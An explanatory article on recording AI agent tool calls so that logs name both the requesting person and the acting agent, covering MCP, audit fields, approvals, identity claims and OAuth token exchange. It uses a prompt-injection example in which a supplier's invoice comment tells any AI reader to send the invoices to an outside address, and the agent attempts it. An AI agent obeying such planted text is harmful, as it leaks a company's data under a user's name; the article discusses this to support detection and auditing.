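# Logging AI agent actions under a human identity, with credentials redacted

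## Why ordinary logs do not show who was behind an agent's action

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools. It might query a database, edit a file or send a message because someone asked it to. The logs of the systems it acts on typically record a single account name for each action. Logging agent actions under a human identity means recording both the person who asked and the agent that acted. It also means keeping passwords and other secrets out of the logs, since the text of the agent's requests often contains them.

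When people operated software directly, a log needed only one name because the person who clicked had taken the action. With a language model that has no tools, the user still acts, because the model can only suggest steps (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, treats a button click or a submitted form as a clear and auditable sign of what the user meant. An agent starts from a less explicit request, such as a sentence, a forwarded email thread or a scanned invoice with a voice message. It has to infer what to do and how far its permission extends, then act without the user clicking on the specific action.

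### Agents, tool calls and the Model Context Protocol

A tool call is one request by an agent to a system outside the model. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes how tool calls work. The runtime, which is the program that runs the agent, gives the model a list of tools, each with a description and the inputs it accepts. The model produces a structured request with a tool's name and its arguments. The runtime executes the request and returns the result to the model, which may then choose another tool. So when an agent queries a database, the model never accesses the database directly, and four parties can be involved in the query: the user who wanted something, the model that chose the action, the runtime that holds the password, and the service that receives the request.

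Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024. *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presents it as an open standard that replaces separate custom connections for each data source. MCP has spread quickly. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026.

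The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among a host, clients and servers. The host is the application in which the person types. It runs one client for each outside connection, and each client connects to exactly one server, a small program that wraps a database, a mail system or some other resource. Servers receive only the information they need, while the full conversation stays with the host. This sensibly limits what a server can leak, but it also means that a database server never receives the message that led to a query.

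The request itself does not show who was behind the action either. The Model Context Protocol's *2026-07-28 release candidate* (2026) shows a tool call as one self-contained message with the tool's name, its arguments and metadata such as the protocol version and the client software's name and version. The same revision removed the session identifier that earlier versions attached to every request from a client, so a server can no longer use it to tell that two calls belong together.

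### How a system learns who is calling

If the person's identity reaches the receiving system at all, it is normally in an access token. An access token is a string that an authorization server issues after someone has signed in and approved a request. The authorization server is often part of the identity provider, the service that holds an organization's accounts and signs people in so that other applications don't need to keep passwords. The client attaches the token to each later request, and the receiving system uses it to determine what the caller may do and, depending on the token, on whose behalf.

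In MCP, the client first calls a server without a token, and the server rejects the call and points to its authorization server. A browser window opens, the user signs in and consents, and the client receives a token for the server it called.

The rules allow two ways around this arrangement. First, under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), authorization is optional, and servers that run on the user's own machine and communicate through standard input and output should skip the token procedure and take credentials from the environment, meaning the values set on that machine. These may well include the user's own database password. Second, a token for the MCP server does not open the database, so the server needs another credential. South notes that MCP has not fully standardized how the server gets one, so developers build their own solutions. The credential they choose determines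 the name in the database's log.

### Audit logs, debugging logs and traces

A company can collect large amounts of data about its agents and still lack the records an investigator needs. Three kinds of record look alike on screen but serve different purposes.

An audit log exists to establish responsibility. SUSE's *Understanding Linux audit* describes the purpose of one such system as determining whether security policy was violated "and by whom". A debugging log holds whatever a programmer thought would help find a fault, and the programmer can later change or delete it without harm. A performance trace follows one request through several programs and measures how long each step took.

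MCP's 2026 revision standardizes the names of trace fields, so that one trace can follow a tool call from the host through the server to whatever the server calls next. It also deprecates the protocol's own logging feature and directs developers to a program's error output or to OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting traces, metrics and logs. These tools can carry a user's identity if a developer adds it, but traces also work without it. For example, a trace can show that a query took 240 milliseconds and came from the agent's server without showing whose query it was.

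### One request, from prompt to mailbox

Priya Nair (priya.nair@example.com) asks an agent to pull last month's unpaid invoices and send them to a colleague. She signed in to the agent's application through her company's identity provider, which logged her account, the time and the application. The application (the host) can record her prompt and all of the model's output. If another company runs the model, that company may also keep a log, but it probably sees only the application's key, not which employee made the request.

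The model's first tool call is a database query. Its arguments include a connection string, which contains the database's address, an account name and that account's password. The client sends the call to the MCP server, perhaps through a gateway, a component that can check, record or block tool calls. The gateway and the server can each write a log, and any log that includes the full arguments also includes the password. The server then connects to the database with the account in the connection string, and the database records the account, the time and, if an administrator has enabled it, the text of the query.

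The model receives the rows, drafts a message and makes its second tool call, which sends an email. The call again passes through a client and a server to the mail system, which records the sending account, the recipient and the time. The colleague's mailbox keeps a copy with a sender's address.

That makes seven or eight places where a log could exist. Only the host is sure to have had access to Priya's account, her words and both tool calls. But investigations start where somebody noticed something odd, which is usually the database or the mailbox and seldom the host.

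### The person disappears, or the agent does

Suppose the connection string belongs to a service account, an account for a program rather than a person, which every agent in the company shares. Suppose instead that the agent found Priya's own database login on her machine and used that. In simplified form, the database would record one of these two lines:

```
2026-10-05 09:14:07  account=svc-agents   SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE status='unpaid' ...
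2026-10-05 09:14:07  account=priya.nair   SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE status='unpaid' ...
```

The first line does not mention Priya. Any employee with access to any of the agents could have caused the query, and so could an outsider who had stolen the password. Surapani and colleagues call this an attribution gap, meaning that the credential is valid and every formal check passes, but nothing links the call to a task that a human authorized. They consider such a call more dangerous than one without any credentials, because it looks legitimate. That seems right at least for detection, since security teams watch for failed logins and this query did not involve one.

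The second line looks better but may be worse, because it names a real person and omits the agent, which gives an investigator little reason to look further. hoop.dev's *An agent changed production. The audit log blamed a person* gives an illustrative example, not a documented incident, in which a database row changes at 2 a.m. under the name of an engineer who was asleep. An agent she had started on Friday afternoon was still running on her login. hoop.dev sells a gateway to prevent this, but the mechanism is clear, since a database attributes a query to whoever owns the login. South reports that calls agents make on a user's behalf often look just like the user's own in the log. Auth0's *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation*, also from a vendor, extends the point to online services, where an agent that uses a token under the user's identity can leave a trail that looks like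 ordinary user access.

The difference matters most to Priya when something goes wrong. A supplier might type an instruction into the comment field of an invoice, telling any AI system that reads it to copy the list to an outside address. This kind of attack is known as prompt injection, and agents sometimes obey the instruction. If the agent sends the message from Priya's account, the mail log shows Priya Nair sending her company's unpaid invoices to a stranger. Every field in that entry is accurate, but the security team can't use it to find what else the agent did that morning, or to shut the agent out without shutting Priya out as well.

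Both failures can occur in one task. A company might connect its agents to the database through the service account and to email through each user's mailbox. The database then logs the query under `svc-agents`, the email system logs the message under `priya.nair`, and nothing in either entry links the two.

To replace the borrowed login, hoop.dev recommends giving each agent its own account. The log then identifies the agent, but if two hundred employees use that agent, it no longer shows that Priya was behind the action. South calls for a credential with separate identifiers for the human and the agent, so that the component that checks a request can record both.

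### What a good record has to answer

An investigator needs to know who asked, which agent acted, under what authority, on what resource and with what result. For the invoice query, the two log lines do unequally badly:

| Question | Full answer | Shared service account | Borrowed login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | Priya Nair | Missing | Priya Nair |
| Which agent acted? | The invoice agent, and which running copy of it | Only the account that all agents share | Missing |
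| Under what authority? | Priya's request to read and send last month's unpaid invoices | Everything the service account may do | Everything Priya may do |
| On what resource? | The invoice table | Present | Present |
| With what result? | Success, and the number of rows | Depends on the database's settings | Depends on the database's settings |

Neither line shows what authority the agent had for the action, which is the question people most easily overlook. An account's permissions show what the agent could do, but not what Priya asked for or whether she approved this particular step. Auth0 lists approval among the things to establish after an incident, along with how the agent obtained access.

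Older rules on audit records only partly answer these questions. Tarleton State University's *AU-3* reproduces a general control from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which says a record should establish the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of any individuals, subjects or objects associated with it. A strict reader could take that last item to require both Priya and the agent, while a lenient one could accept `svc-agents`. CSF Tools' *03.03.02* quotes an earlier NIST requirement that organizations be able to trace the actions of individual users uniquely to those users. The shared account plainly breaks that rule. The borrowed login appears to satisfy it, and might pass a checklist audit, because every action does lead to exactly one user.

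In February 2026, NIST published a draft concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues' *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). NIST (2026) asked for comments on topics including auditing and non-repudiation, which means having evidence strong enough that nobody can credibly deny an action later. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the proposed project would look at logs that link an action to the agent's own identity, and that identity to the human who delegated the permission.

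### The Linux login identifier

System administrators had this problem before AI agents existed. On Unix and Linux machines, several people may be able to switch to root, the administrator account with full privileges, and whatever they do next runs as root. A log that records only one name per action would show root for all of them.

Linux solves this by recording a second user identifier. When someone logs in, the system assigns a login identifier, and every process that person starts inherits it, even after a switch to another account, as Red Hat's *Understanding Audit log files* explains. The audit record keeps this value (`auid`) beside the identifier of the account in use (`uid`). If user 1000 becomes root and edits a file, the record contains `auid=1000` and `uid=0`, which shows who logged in and whose privileges they used. Oracle's *SunSHIELD Basic Security Module Guide*, an older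 manual for Sun's systems, describes the same idea. The scheme depends on setting the login identifier only at login. Linux-PAM's *pam_loginuid(8)*, the manual page for the module that sets it, warns administrators not to use the module with commands that switch accounts, since this would replace the original person's identifier with that of the new account.

This inheritance works only from one process to the next on a single machine. A background service that the system starts by itself has no login to inherit from, so the login value in its records is empty even while it fetches a file for a particular user. An agent platform that handles requests from a whole company is this kind of service. Priya's query inherits nothing from her login, because it is not a process she started on the database machine. The request therefore has to include her identity, and each system that handles the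 request has to record it.

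## What the record of a tool call contains, and how it names the person

Formats for recording tool calls differ but share most of their fields. Each record is usually a JSON object, a block of named values that people and programs can both read. The example below records Priya's database query, using illustrative field names. It assumes her company keeps its accounts in Entra ID, Microsoft's directory service.

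```
{
  "time": "2026-10-05T09:14:07.212Z",
  "event_id": "ev-81c2",
  "session_id": "se-4471",
  "prompt_id": "pr-09d3",
  "person": {
    "tenant_id": "7d1e...",
    "object_id": "c52a...",
    "label": "priya.nair@example.com"
  },
  "agent": {
    "id": "invoice-agent",
    "copy": "run-3315",
    "version": "2.4.1",
    "model": "example-model-5"
  },
  "tool": "finance-db/run_query",
  "operation": "read",
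  "target": "finance.invoices",
  "account": "svc-agents",
  "policy": { "decision": "allow", "rule": "finance-staff-read-invoices" },
  "approval": { "source": "not_required" },
  "outcome": { "status": "success", "rows": 37 }
}
```

The record omits the call's arguments, which contain the database password. Each remaining field holds information that an investigator might want.

| Field | Question |
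|---|---|
| `time` | When did the call happen? |
| `event_id` | Which record is this, if somebody needs to cite it or match it to another? |
| `session_id`, `prompt_id` | What else did the agent do in this session, and in response to this request? |
| `person` | Who asked? |
| `agent` | Which agent acted, in which running copy and version? |
| `tool`, `operation` | What did the agent do, and through which tool? |
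| `target`, `account` | What did it act on, and which login did that system see? |
| `policy` | Which standing rule allowed or blocked the call? |
| `approval` | Did anybody agree to this particular step? |
| `outcome` | What was the result? |

A session can last all day and cover dozens of requests, so a session identifier alone doesn't show which request led to which action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also gives each prompt an identifier and repeats it on every event until the next prompt. If Priya's agent did the same, searching for that identifier would return her request, the query and the email together. Claude Code numbers its events, but the count restarts whenever the program does, so Anthropic advises sorting events by time and using the number only to break ties.

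The record needs more than the agent's name, because developers can replace an agent's instructions or model and keep the name. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format that requires the agent's version but makes the model optional. That seems too lenient, since the same software can behave quite differently with another model. Microsoft Entra's audit log also separates a running agent from its template. Each agent identity has a `blueprintId` that points to its template, so a company that finds a fault in a template can look up every agent that uses it.

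A tool called `run_query` can delete rows as well as read them, so the recording software has to determine the operation from the query itself, not the tool's name. The `account` field holds the login that the database received. In the record of Priya's query, `person` and `account` serve the same purposes as `auid` and `uid` on Linux.

The company doesn't control some of these values. Solace's *Managing Audit and Compliance*, the documentation for a platform that runs agents, notes that the user identifier comes from a token and the tool's name from a request. In a plain text log, an attacker who controls either value could insert a line break and forge an entry. Solace's standard JSON output escapes line breaks, and the software prints a warning at startup if an administrator chooses another format.

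### Refused calls and approvals

Suppose the agent obeys the instruction that the supplier typed into the invoice, but a rule blocks the message. The record of this second call would differ from the first mainly in these fields:

```
  "tool": "mail/send",
  "operation": "send",
  "target": "billing@outsider.example",
  "policy": { "decision": "deny", "rule": "no-invoice-data-outside" },
  "outcome": { "status": "not_run" }
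```

The mail system never receives this call, so it doesn't log it. The agent-side record may be the only evidence of the attempt, and is also the best early sign that somebody has tampered with an invoice.

A company can easily miss such refusals. Claude Code writes a `tool_decision` event when a person or a rule accepts or rejects a call, and a `tool_result` event only after a tool has run. An investigator can match the two by their shared `tool_use_id`, but a company that collects only results will not see rejected calls. Solace's product, by contrast, logs refusals as warnings, together with the permissions the caller lacked, but logs permission grants at the debugging level, which many companies switch off in production. Their logs still show the completed tool call, without the decision that allowed it.

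Sharif's format has a `denied` outcome and a list of reason codes, such as `CAPABILITY_NOT_GRANTED` and `AGENT_REVOKED`. If the agent's own decision step denies an action, the recorder must write the entry before the action would have run, because a later entry doesn't show that the refusal stopped anything. For high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act, Sharif requires a record before every action that changes outside data, and expects another after it. In the earlier record, `success` means only that the agent had permission to proceed, so anyone who counts successes without checking the `record_phase` field will include actions that never finished.

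Microsoft's entrabot, an agent that can work under its own directory account, avoids this confusion. According to Microsoft's *Audit*, entrabot writes `pending` before a file operation and `success` or `failure` afterwards. A `pending` entry with neither after it suggests that the program crashed partway. But entrabot's documented outcomes don't include a refusal, so a blocked call would have to appear as a failure or not at all.

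Approval is difficult to record because people often approve things in advance. Claude Code logs `user_temporary` when the user clicks "Yes" for one call and `user_permanent` when the user also chooses not to be asked again. In an interactive session, it logs later calls that match the saved choice as `config`. It also uses `config` for an administrator's policy, a tool it treats as inherently safe, and a failure of the permission prompt. The event doesn't show which of these applied. If Priya had clicked "don't ask again" in August, her October query would show `config`, and her approval would be two months earlier in the log.

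In sessions that another program starts, Claude Code records `user_permanent` again for every later tool call that matches a saved rule. In those sessions, the value could refer to a click a minute ago or a rule from last month, so an investigator has to know the session type before interpreting the field.

Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, has an automatic mode in which a classifier, rather than a person, can judge whether a call is acceptable. Anthropic records the classifier's verdict as `allow`, `block`, `no_verdict` or `unavailable`, and Cowork denies the call in the last two cases because it has no usable answer. The general `source` field again contains `config`. A more useful approval field would record who or what made the decision, when, and how long it was to last.

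### Four ways to identify Priya

Designers often fill the person field with whatever the sign-in system provides. Solace's `userID` may be an email address, an employee number or an OpenID Connect subject, depending on the company's identity provider. Two companies could therefore run the same product, and only one could still match old log entries to an employee whose email address changed with her name.

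Many identity providers use the OpenID Connect standard to tell an application who has signed in. The provider issues a token containing claims, which are named pieces of information about the user. The `iss` (issuer) claim identifies the provider, and the `sub` (subject) claim identifies an account at that provider. Two providers can each have a subject 1001, so `sub` is unique only together with `iss`. The OpenID Foundation's *OpenID Connect Core 1.0* covers this under "Claim Stability and Uniqueness". Microsoft interprets the standard to mean that an application does not conform if it uses anything except this pair as its primary account key.

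Microsoft's tokens contain another pair of identifiers. The tenant identifier (`tid`) specifies the account's tenant, which is one organization's directory in Entra, and the object identifier (`oid`) specifies the account within that directory. This pair exists alongside `sub` because Entra gives each user a different subject in each application. That makes it harder for applications to track people by combining their records, but it also means that the agent's host and another application would record Priya under two unrelated subjects. Her object identifier is the same in both, so it is the better key for a log that covers several applications.

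| Identifier | Priya changes her name | The company gives her old address to someone else | She is a guest in a partner's tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | Usually changes | Now points to the new holder | Usually the same |
| UPN | Usually changes | May now belong to the new holder | Rewritten, with her home address inside it |
| `iss` + `sub` | Stays the same | Still identifies Priya | Different |
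| `tid` + `oid` | Stays the same | Still identifies Priya | Different |

If Priya marries next spring and becomes Priya Menon, the company will change her UPN and email address to match. A search of the log for `priya.menon@example.com` will then find nothing from before the change, and a search for her old address will find nothing after it. An investigator who doesn't know about the change, and so searches only for the new address, will conclude that she started using the agent in spring.

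The problem gets worse if the company hires another Priya Nair and gives her the first one's old address. A search for `priya.nair@example.com` then returns both women's actions under one name, with only the dates to separate them. The new employee might have to explain a query from October 2026, when she worked somewhere else. The two women have different object identifiers, so a log that uses those keeps their actions separate even if no one remembers that the address was reassigned.

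The ranking reverses for guest accounts, because the email address is the value most likely to match across logs. If a partner company invites Priya into its tenant, the partner's directory creates a separate user entry for her with a new object identifier and a UPN such as `priya.nair_example.com#EXT#@partner.onmicrosoft.com`. When her agent fetches a contract from the partner, the partner's log and her own company's log contain different keys for her. For guests, the log record should also contain the home tenant and, if the system can obtain it, the guest's identifier there.

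### Account takeover through a false email address

In 2023 Descope, a company that sells sign-in software, described an attack it called nOAuth. It worked against applications that let people from any organization sign in with a Microsoft account. After sign-in, the application received a token, and some applications used the token's email claim to find the customer's account.

The administrator of an Entra tenant could enter any address in a user's email field, and Microsoft did not check that the user controlled it. An attacker could create a new tenant, set an account's email address to `priya.nair@example.com`, and use that account to sign in to the application. The token was genuine and the email address matched, so the application opened Priya's account. The attacker never signed in at Priya's company, so didn't need her password or have to pass the company's extra sign-in checks.

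Microsoft responded by leaving unverified addresses out of the tokens for newly registered applications by default, and it told developers not to use email to identify users. These steps didn't fix applications that already relied on the email claim. In 2025 Semperis, another identity-security company, tested 104 applications and found nine that were still vulnerable. The sample is too small to reliably estimate the rate for all applications, but nine is a lot two years after a public warning.

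nOAuth is a flaw in sign-in, and better logging would not have prevented it. It matters here because a log that identifies people by email repeats the same mistake. If the attacker used Priya's account to start an agent, such a log would attribute every tool call to Priya. If the log had copied `tid` and `oid` from the token, an investigator would see at once that the caller came from a foreign tenant. The risk is much smaller for an agent that accepts sign-ins only from its own company's tenant, where outsiders can't supply an email claim. Name changes and reused addresses are the likelier trouble there.

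### Storing a key and a label

Logs usually store both kinds of identifier. The immutable one is the key for searching and matching, and the email address or UPN is a readable label, copied into the record when the event occurs. The sample record stores them in `tenant_id`, `object_id` and `label`.

A label copied at the time of the call keeps the name that people used then, even after the directory entry changes or is deleted. If a log viewer instead looked up the name in the directory whenever somebody opened a record, Priya's October query would appear under Priya Menon, a name that her colleagues' emails from October don't contain. After the company deleted her account, the viewer might show no name at all.

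Storing both has drawbacks. An investigator usually begins with a name, so she must find the key in the directory or in an old record that contains both. The label also puts personal data in every record, which leads some companies to use a pseudonym instead. An immutable identifier belongs to an account, which may not last as long as a person's connection with the company. According to a reply in the forum thread *Can I trust the access token sub claim for identifying user?*, the subject in Okta, another identity provider, survives a change of email address, but a new account gets a new subject. If Priya leaves and comes back two years later to a new account, the log will show her as two people. An employee number can link the two histories if the personnel department gives her the old one again.

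Even with these problems, the identifier pair is a better key than email. A split history is annoying, but someone who knows Priya returned can repair it. A log that merges two people under one address is worse, because it can mislead a reader who has no reason to suspect a mistake. The approach works only if developers store the whole pair, since an object identifier without its tenant or a subject without its issuer can be ambiguous. They also have to match on the key even when the label is easier to type.

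### When no user is present

Suppose Priya tells the agent to repeat the invoice task on the first of every month. On 1 November, the agent runs the query at six in the morning, while she is asleep. The person field should name Priya because she asked for the task. But the record also needs to show which schedule started the run and when she set it up. Otherwise, the entry is as misleading as the one in hoop.dev's example of the sleeping engineer.

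When the finance department sets up an agent for its own routine work, no individual asks for each run. Microsoft lets such an agent have its own user account, with a UPN like `invoice-agent@example.com`, and Entra logs the account's activity as user events. The `agentType` field is `agentIDuser` for an agent's user account and `notAgentic` for an ordinary user, application or service. A report that doesn't use this field will count the agent as an employee. Programs that read the log through Microsoft Graph have to send a special request header to receive the `agentIDuser` value.

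The remaining question is which human to name, if any. Microsoft's directory distinguishes an owner, who administers the agent, from a sponsor, who answers for its purpose and decides whether the company still needs it. The sponsor seems the natural contact for a security team investigating a strange query, but she didn't ask for the query and may not know it happened. Putting her name in the field for the person who asked would make the record false in much the same way as a borrowed login.

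It is better to leave the person field explicitly empty and record the sponsor in a separate field. That field should name the sponsor at the time of the event, for the same reason that the record contains Priya's old name. An empty person field is consistent with NIST's older requirement on tracing users' actions, because no user acted here, though some auditors may still cite that requirement to object.

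An empty field can also mean that the software lost the name. In entrabot's log, the value `none` stands for an unauthenticated or unknown identity, which differs from a run that nobody requested. If a log uses one blank for both, an investigator can't distinguish a routine nightly job from a bug that dropped Priya's identity. Two separate values, such as `no_requester` and `unknown`, would solve this with almost no extra work.

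In other products, a person is involved but the log doesn't identify them. Claude Tag, for example, lets people call Claude into a shared Slack channel, where it works under the organization's shared identity. Anthropic warns administrators not to rely on the user fields to find out who tagged it. With an agent that watches a mailbox, the log could instead name the wrong person. A supplier's email may trigger a tool call, but the supplier has no authority to give the agent, so the record should list the email as the trigger and leave the sender out of the person field.

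### How existing formats name the person and the agent

Existing formats tend to describe either the person or the agent well, but seldom both. Claude Code's events mainly describe the person. When a developer signs in with a Claude account, every event includes the developer's email address, two account identifiers and the organization. Claude Code has no separate service account in such a session, so Anthropic attributes its commands and file edits to the developer. The events identify the agent mainly by product name and version. Traces, which are in beta and off by default, can add identifiers for a sub-agent and the agent that started it.

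Its `user.id` field can identify either an installation or a person. According to Anthropic, it normally holds a random number that Claude Code creates on first use, and anyone who deletes the settings file gets a new one. When the developer signs in through Anthropic's gateway for companies, the field holds the subject from the company's identity provider instead. A report that groups events by `user.id` without checking the kind of session will mix up installations and people.

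Cowork uses a similar set of fields. Anthropic's *Monitoring* lists the user's email address, account identifiers and an anonymous installation number among the attributes of every event. On deployments where users have no Anthropic account, events lack those account fields, and a separate `enduser.id` attribute identifies the signed-in user if the company has configured it.

Microsoft introduces entrabot's log as proof that the agent, and not the human, performed each action. Every event has an `agent_id` and an attribution type: `agent` means that the agent used its own account, and `delegated-human` means that it used a person's token. The logs in the previous section couldn't make this useful distinction. But entrabot has no dedicated field for the person, so a `delegated-human` entry doesn't show whose token the agent used unless a developer adds the name to the free-form metadata. The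 attribution type also defaults to `agent`. If a developer forgets to set it, a call made with Priya's token will appear as the agent's own, so Microsoft's description of the log as proof is too strong.

The twelve mandatory fields in Sharif's format also describe the agent's activity, including its identifier, version, session, action and outcome, but none identifies the person who asked. A human appears only as an operator who overrides an action or as someone who receives a question the agent passes on. A log that followed the format exactly could show that the invoice agent queried a finance tool successfully but not mention Priya. A developer could identify her in the details of the action, where Sharif asks software to preserve unknown fields, but other companies' tools wouldn't look for her there.

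Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, name both parties. Their sample record of an action has an `actor`, which is the agent, an `on_behalf_of` field for the user, and a delegation chain that lists the two in order. The user may be a person or an organization, so an agent that works for a whole department fits as well. They propose four types of record, linked by a shared identifier, which would divide up Priya's task as follows:

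- An interaction record contains what passes between the user and the agent. Priya's request to find and send the invoices belongs here, and so does any approval or refusal she gives along the way.
- An action record contains the query, at the point where it takes effect. Its `parent_id` refers back to the interaction record that led to it.
- A delegation record becomes necessary if the invoice agent hands the email to a separate mail agent. It contains both agents, the permission that passed between them (`email.send`) and the time at which that permission ends.
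- An authorization transition record contains a change in what the agent may do. If Priya allows it to send email halfway through the task, this record holds the permissions before and after, and her approval as the cause.

An auditor who reads the authorization records in order can reconstruct what the agent was allowed to do at any moment. A single `policy` field gives a less complete account, because permissions may change several times in a long task. However, separate authorization records mean more records to store and join. In the samples, the action record contains no outcome, and the user appears only as `user-123`, with no issuer or tenant to make the number unique. Kühlewind and Birkholz call the field names placeholders and say they still need an unambiguous way to identify each actor.

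| Format | Person who asked | Agent | Refused call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Email and account identifiers after sign-in with a Claude account | Product and version; sub-agents in optional traces | `tool_decision` event with `reject` |
| Cowork | Email and account identifiers, or `enduser.id` | Product and version | `tool_decision` event, with a classifier verdict where one applies |
| entrabot | No dedicated field | `agent_id`, or `unknown` | No separate outcome |
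| Kühlewind and Birkholz | `on_behalf_of` and the delegation chain | `actor` and the delegation chain | A person's refusal goes in an interaction record |
| Sharif | No dedicated field | Identifier, version and session | `denied`, with optional reason codes |

The last two are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many internet standards. Both are individual proposals that the IETF has not adopted, and each expires in early 2027 unless its authors renew it. Sharif's draft is labeled "Standards Track", but this is only the status its author hopes it will reach. A company can borrow good fields from either draft, but it shouldn't tell an auditor that its log follows a standard.

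The reliability of the field that names the person depends on where its value comes from. When Claude Code runs with a plain API key, or through a cloud service such as Amazon Bedrock, it has no Claude account to take a name from. Its events then contain only the installation number and the session, and Anthropic tells companies to attach the user's identity themselves, through centrally managed settings or a program that launches Claude Code. AWS's instructions for collecting Claude Code's metrics have developers set `user.id` and `user.email` directly. Values set this way may be good enough for dividing up a bill, but they are weak evidence of who was using Claude Code, because a developer can easily enter a colleague's address.

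Anthropic's gateway applies the signed-in identity last and ignores any user fields set by the developer. It also adds `identity.source: gateway-oidc` to each export, so a reader can see that the name came from a sign-in. Other formats would benefit from including that field.

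## Carrying the person's identity from the request to the tool

A tool can reliably record that Priya is behind a call only if her identity arrives in a form the tool can check. This is usually an access token in the JSON Web Token (JWT) format, which is a set of claims signed by the authorization server. The tool verifies the signature with a public key, then checks that the token has not expired and that its audience claim (`aud`) contains the tool's address. If these checks pass, the tool can read the user's identifier from the token, and the agent can't have altered it.

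When Priya signs in to the agent's application, the application receives a token for itself. The finance system's audience check should reject that token, because otherwise any application she signed in to could use its own token to read invoices. The agent therefore needs a second token that is valid at the finance system and still contains her identity. A connection string with a password can't carry a token, so the examples below assume that Priya's company has put a finance service that accepts tokens in front of the invoice database.

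### Token exchange, step by step

OAuth is the family of standards that most applications use to obtain access tokens. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), define a request that trades one token for another. Priya's agent would send something like this to her company's authorization server:

```
grant_type         = urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
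subject_token      = (the token from Priya's sign-in)
subject_token_type = urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
actor_token        = (the invoice agent's own token)
actor_token_type   = urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:jwt
resource           = https://finance.example.com
scope              = invoices.read
```

The subject token identifies the person the agent is working for, and the actor token identifies the agent. The last two lines give the service the agent needs to call and the permission it requests there, which OAuth calls a scope. Jones and colleagues let each company decide whether the agent must also authenticate as an OAuth client. The agent should have to, because otherwise anyone who steals Priya's token can exchange it for tokens to other services.

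The authorization server validates both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for this user at this service. RFC 8693 leaves that decision mostly to local policy. If Priya's token contains the optional `may_act` claim, the server can use it to identify a party that may act for her. If either token is invalid or unacceptable under the policy, the server returns the error `invalid_request`. If it won't issue a token for the finance service at all, the error should be `invalid_target`. Only the agent's side and the authorization server can log these refusals.

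If the exchange succeeds, the agent receives a short response with the new token, its type and usually its lifetime in seconds. The response must also list the scope if the server granted something other than what the agent requested. Decoded, the new token could contain these claims:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://finance.example.com",
  "iat": 1791191640,
  "exp": 1791192240,
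  "sub": "c52a...",
  "scope": "invoices.read",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
}
```

The top-level `sub` is the immutable identifier of Priya's account. The `act` (actor) claim contains the agent's identifier. The finance service can check Priya's permissions, apply any rules it has for this agent, and log both parties. The token works for ten minutes and only for reading invoices.

Now suppose the invoice agent hands the email to a separate mail agent. It obtains a token for the mail agent and passes it along with the task. The mail agent then exchanges that token for one that the mail system accepts:

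```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://mail.example.com",
  "iat": 1791191700,
  "exp": 1791192300,
  "sub": "c52a...",
  "scope": "mail.send",
  "act": {
    "sub": "mail-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outermost actor is the current one, and the innermost is the earliest. The delegation chain therefore runs from Priya to the invoice agent to the mail agent. This is easy to misread because the token lists the mail agent before the invoice agent.

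The chain gives the order of the actors but not when they acted, since time claims have no meaning inside `act`. The same agent can also appear twice if it exchanges its own token again, perhaps to narrow the scope, and the server adds a layer for each exchange. The number of layers can therefore be higher than the number of agents.

RFC 8693 requires the mail system to base access decisions only on the top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are listed only for information. The mail system could log that the invoice agent took part, but refusing messages from any chain containing that agent would violate the standard.

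### Impersonation and delegation

If the agent leaves out the actor token, the exchange can only result in impersonation. The new token has Priya as its subject and no `act` claim, so the finance service can't distinguish the agent from Priya. With delegation, the agent keeps a separate identity, and the token identifies both Priya and the agent.

Impersonation is still safer than lending the agent a password. The authorization server can limit the token to one service, one permission and a few minutes. It can also record that the invoice agent requested the exchange, which an investigator can check later. Older services that support only human users need no changes. But the finance service's own log will contain the same misleading line as with a borrowed login, so South recommends replacing impersonation with delegation.

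The authorization server's policy determines whether the new token identifies both the person and the agent, so including an actor token in the request doesn't guarantee delegation. A developer who sends an actor token but never decodes the token that comes back may be using an impersonation token without knowing it.

Many companies instead infer the agent from `client_id`, the identifier of the OAuth client that requested the token. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) argues that this doesn't work in general, because one client registration may cover several agents, requests may pass through intermediary services, and tokens may cross into other organizations. If Priya's company runs its invoice, travel and hiring agents under one registration, all three have the same `client_id`. McGuinness therefore uses `sub` for the person who authorized the work, `act.sub` for the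 agent doing it, and `client_id` for the software registration. A log should store the three values separately, even when two match.

### Microsoft's on-behalf-of flow for agents

Microsoft's on-behalf-of flow has the same purpose as token exchange but uses a different request. For an agent with an identity in Entra, it works as follows:

1. Priya signs in, and the agent's application receives an access token whose audience is the agent's blueprint (its template in Entra).
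2. The blueprint authenticates to Entra with its own credential and obtains a token for one particular agent identity.
3. The agent identity sends Entra both tokens, the blueprint's to authenticate itself and Priya's to show who it is working for. The request includes the parameter `requested_token_use=on_behalf_of`.
4. Entra checks the tokens and whether Priya or an administrator has consented to the permissions, then returns a token for the service that the agent wants to call.

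The finance service would receive a token with claims like these:

```
{
  "aud": "f3b0...",
  "tid": "7d1e...",
  "oid": "c52a...",
  "azp": "91ce...",
  "scp": "Invoices.Read"
}
```

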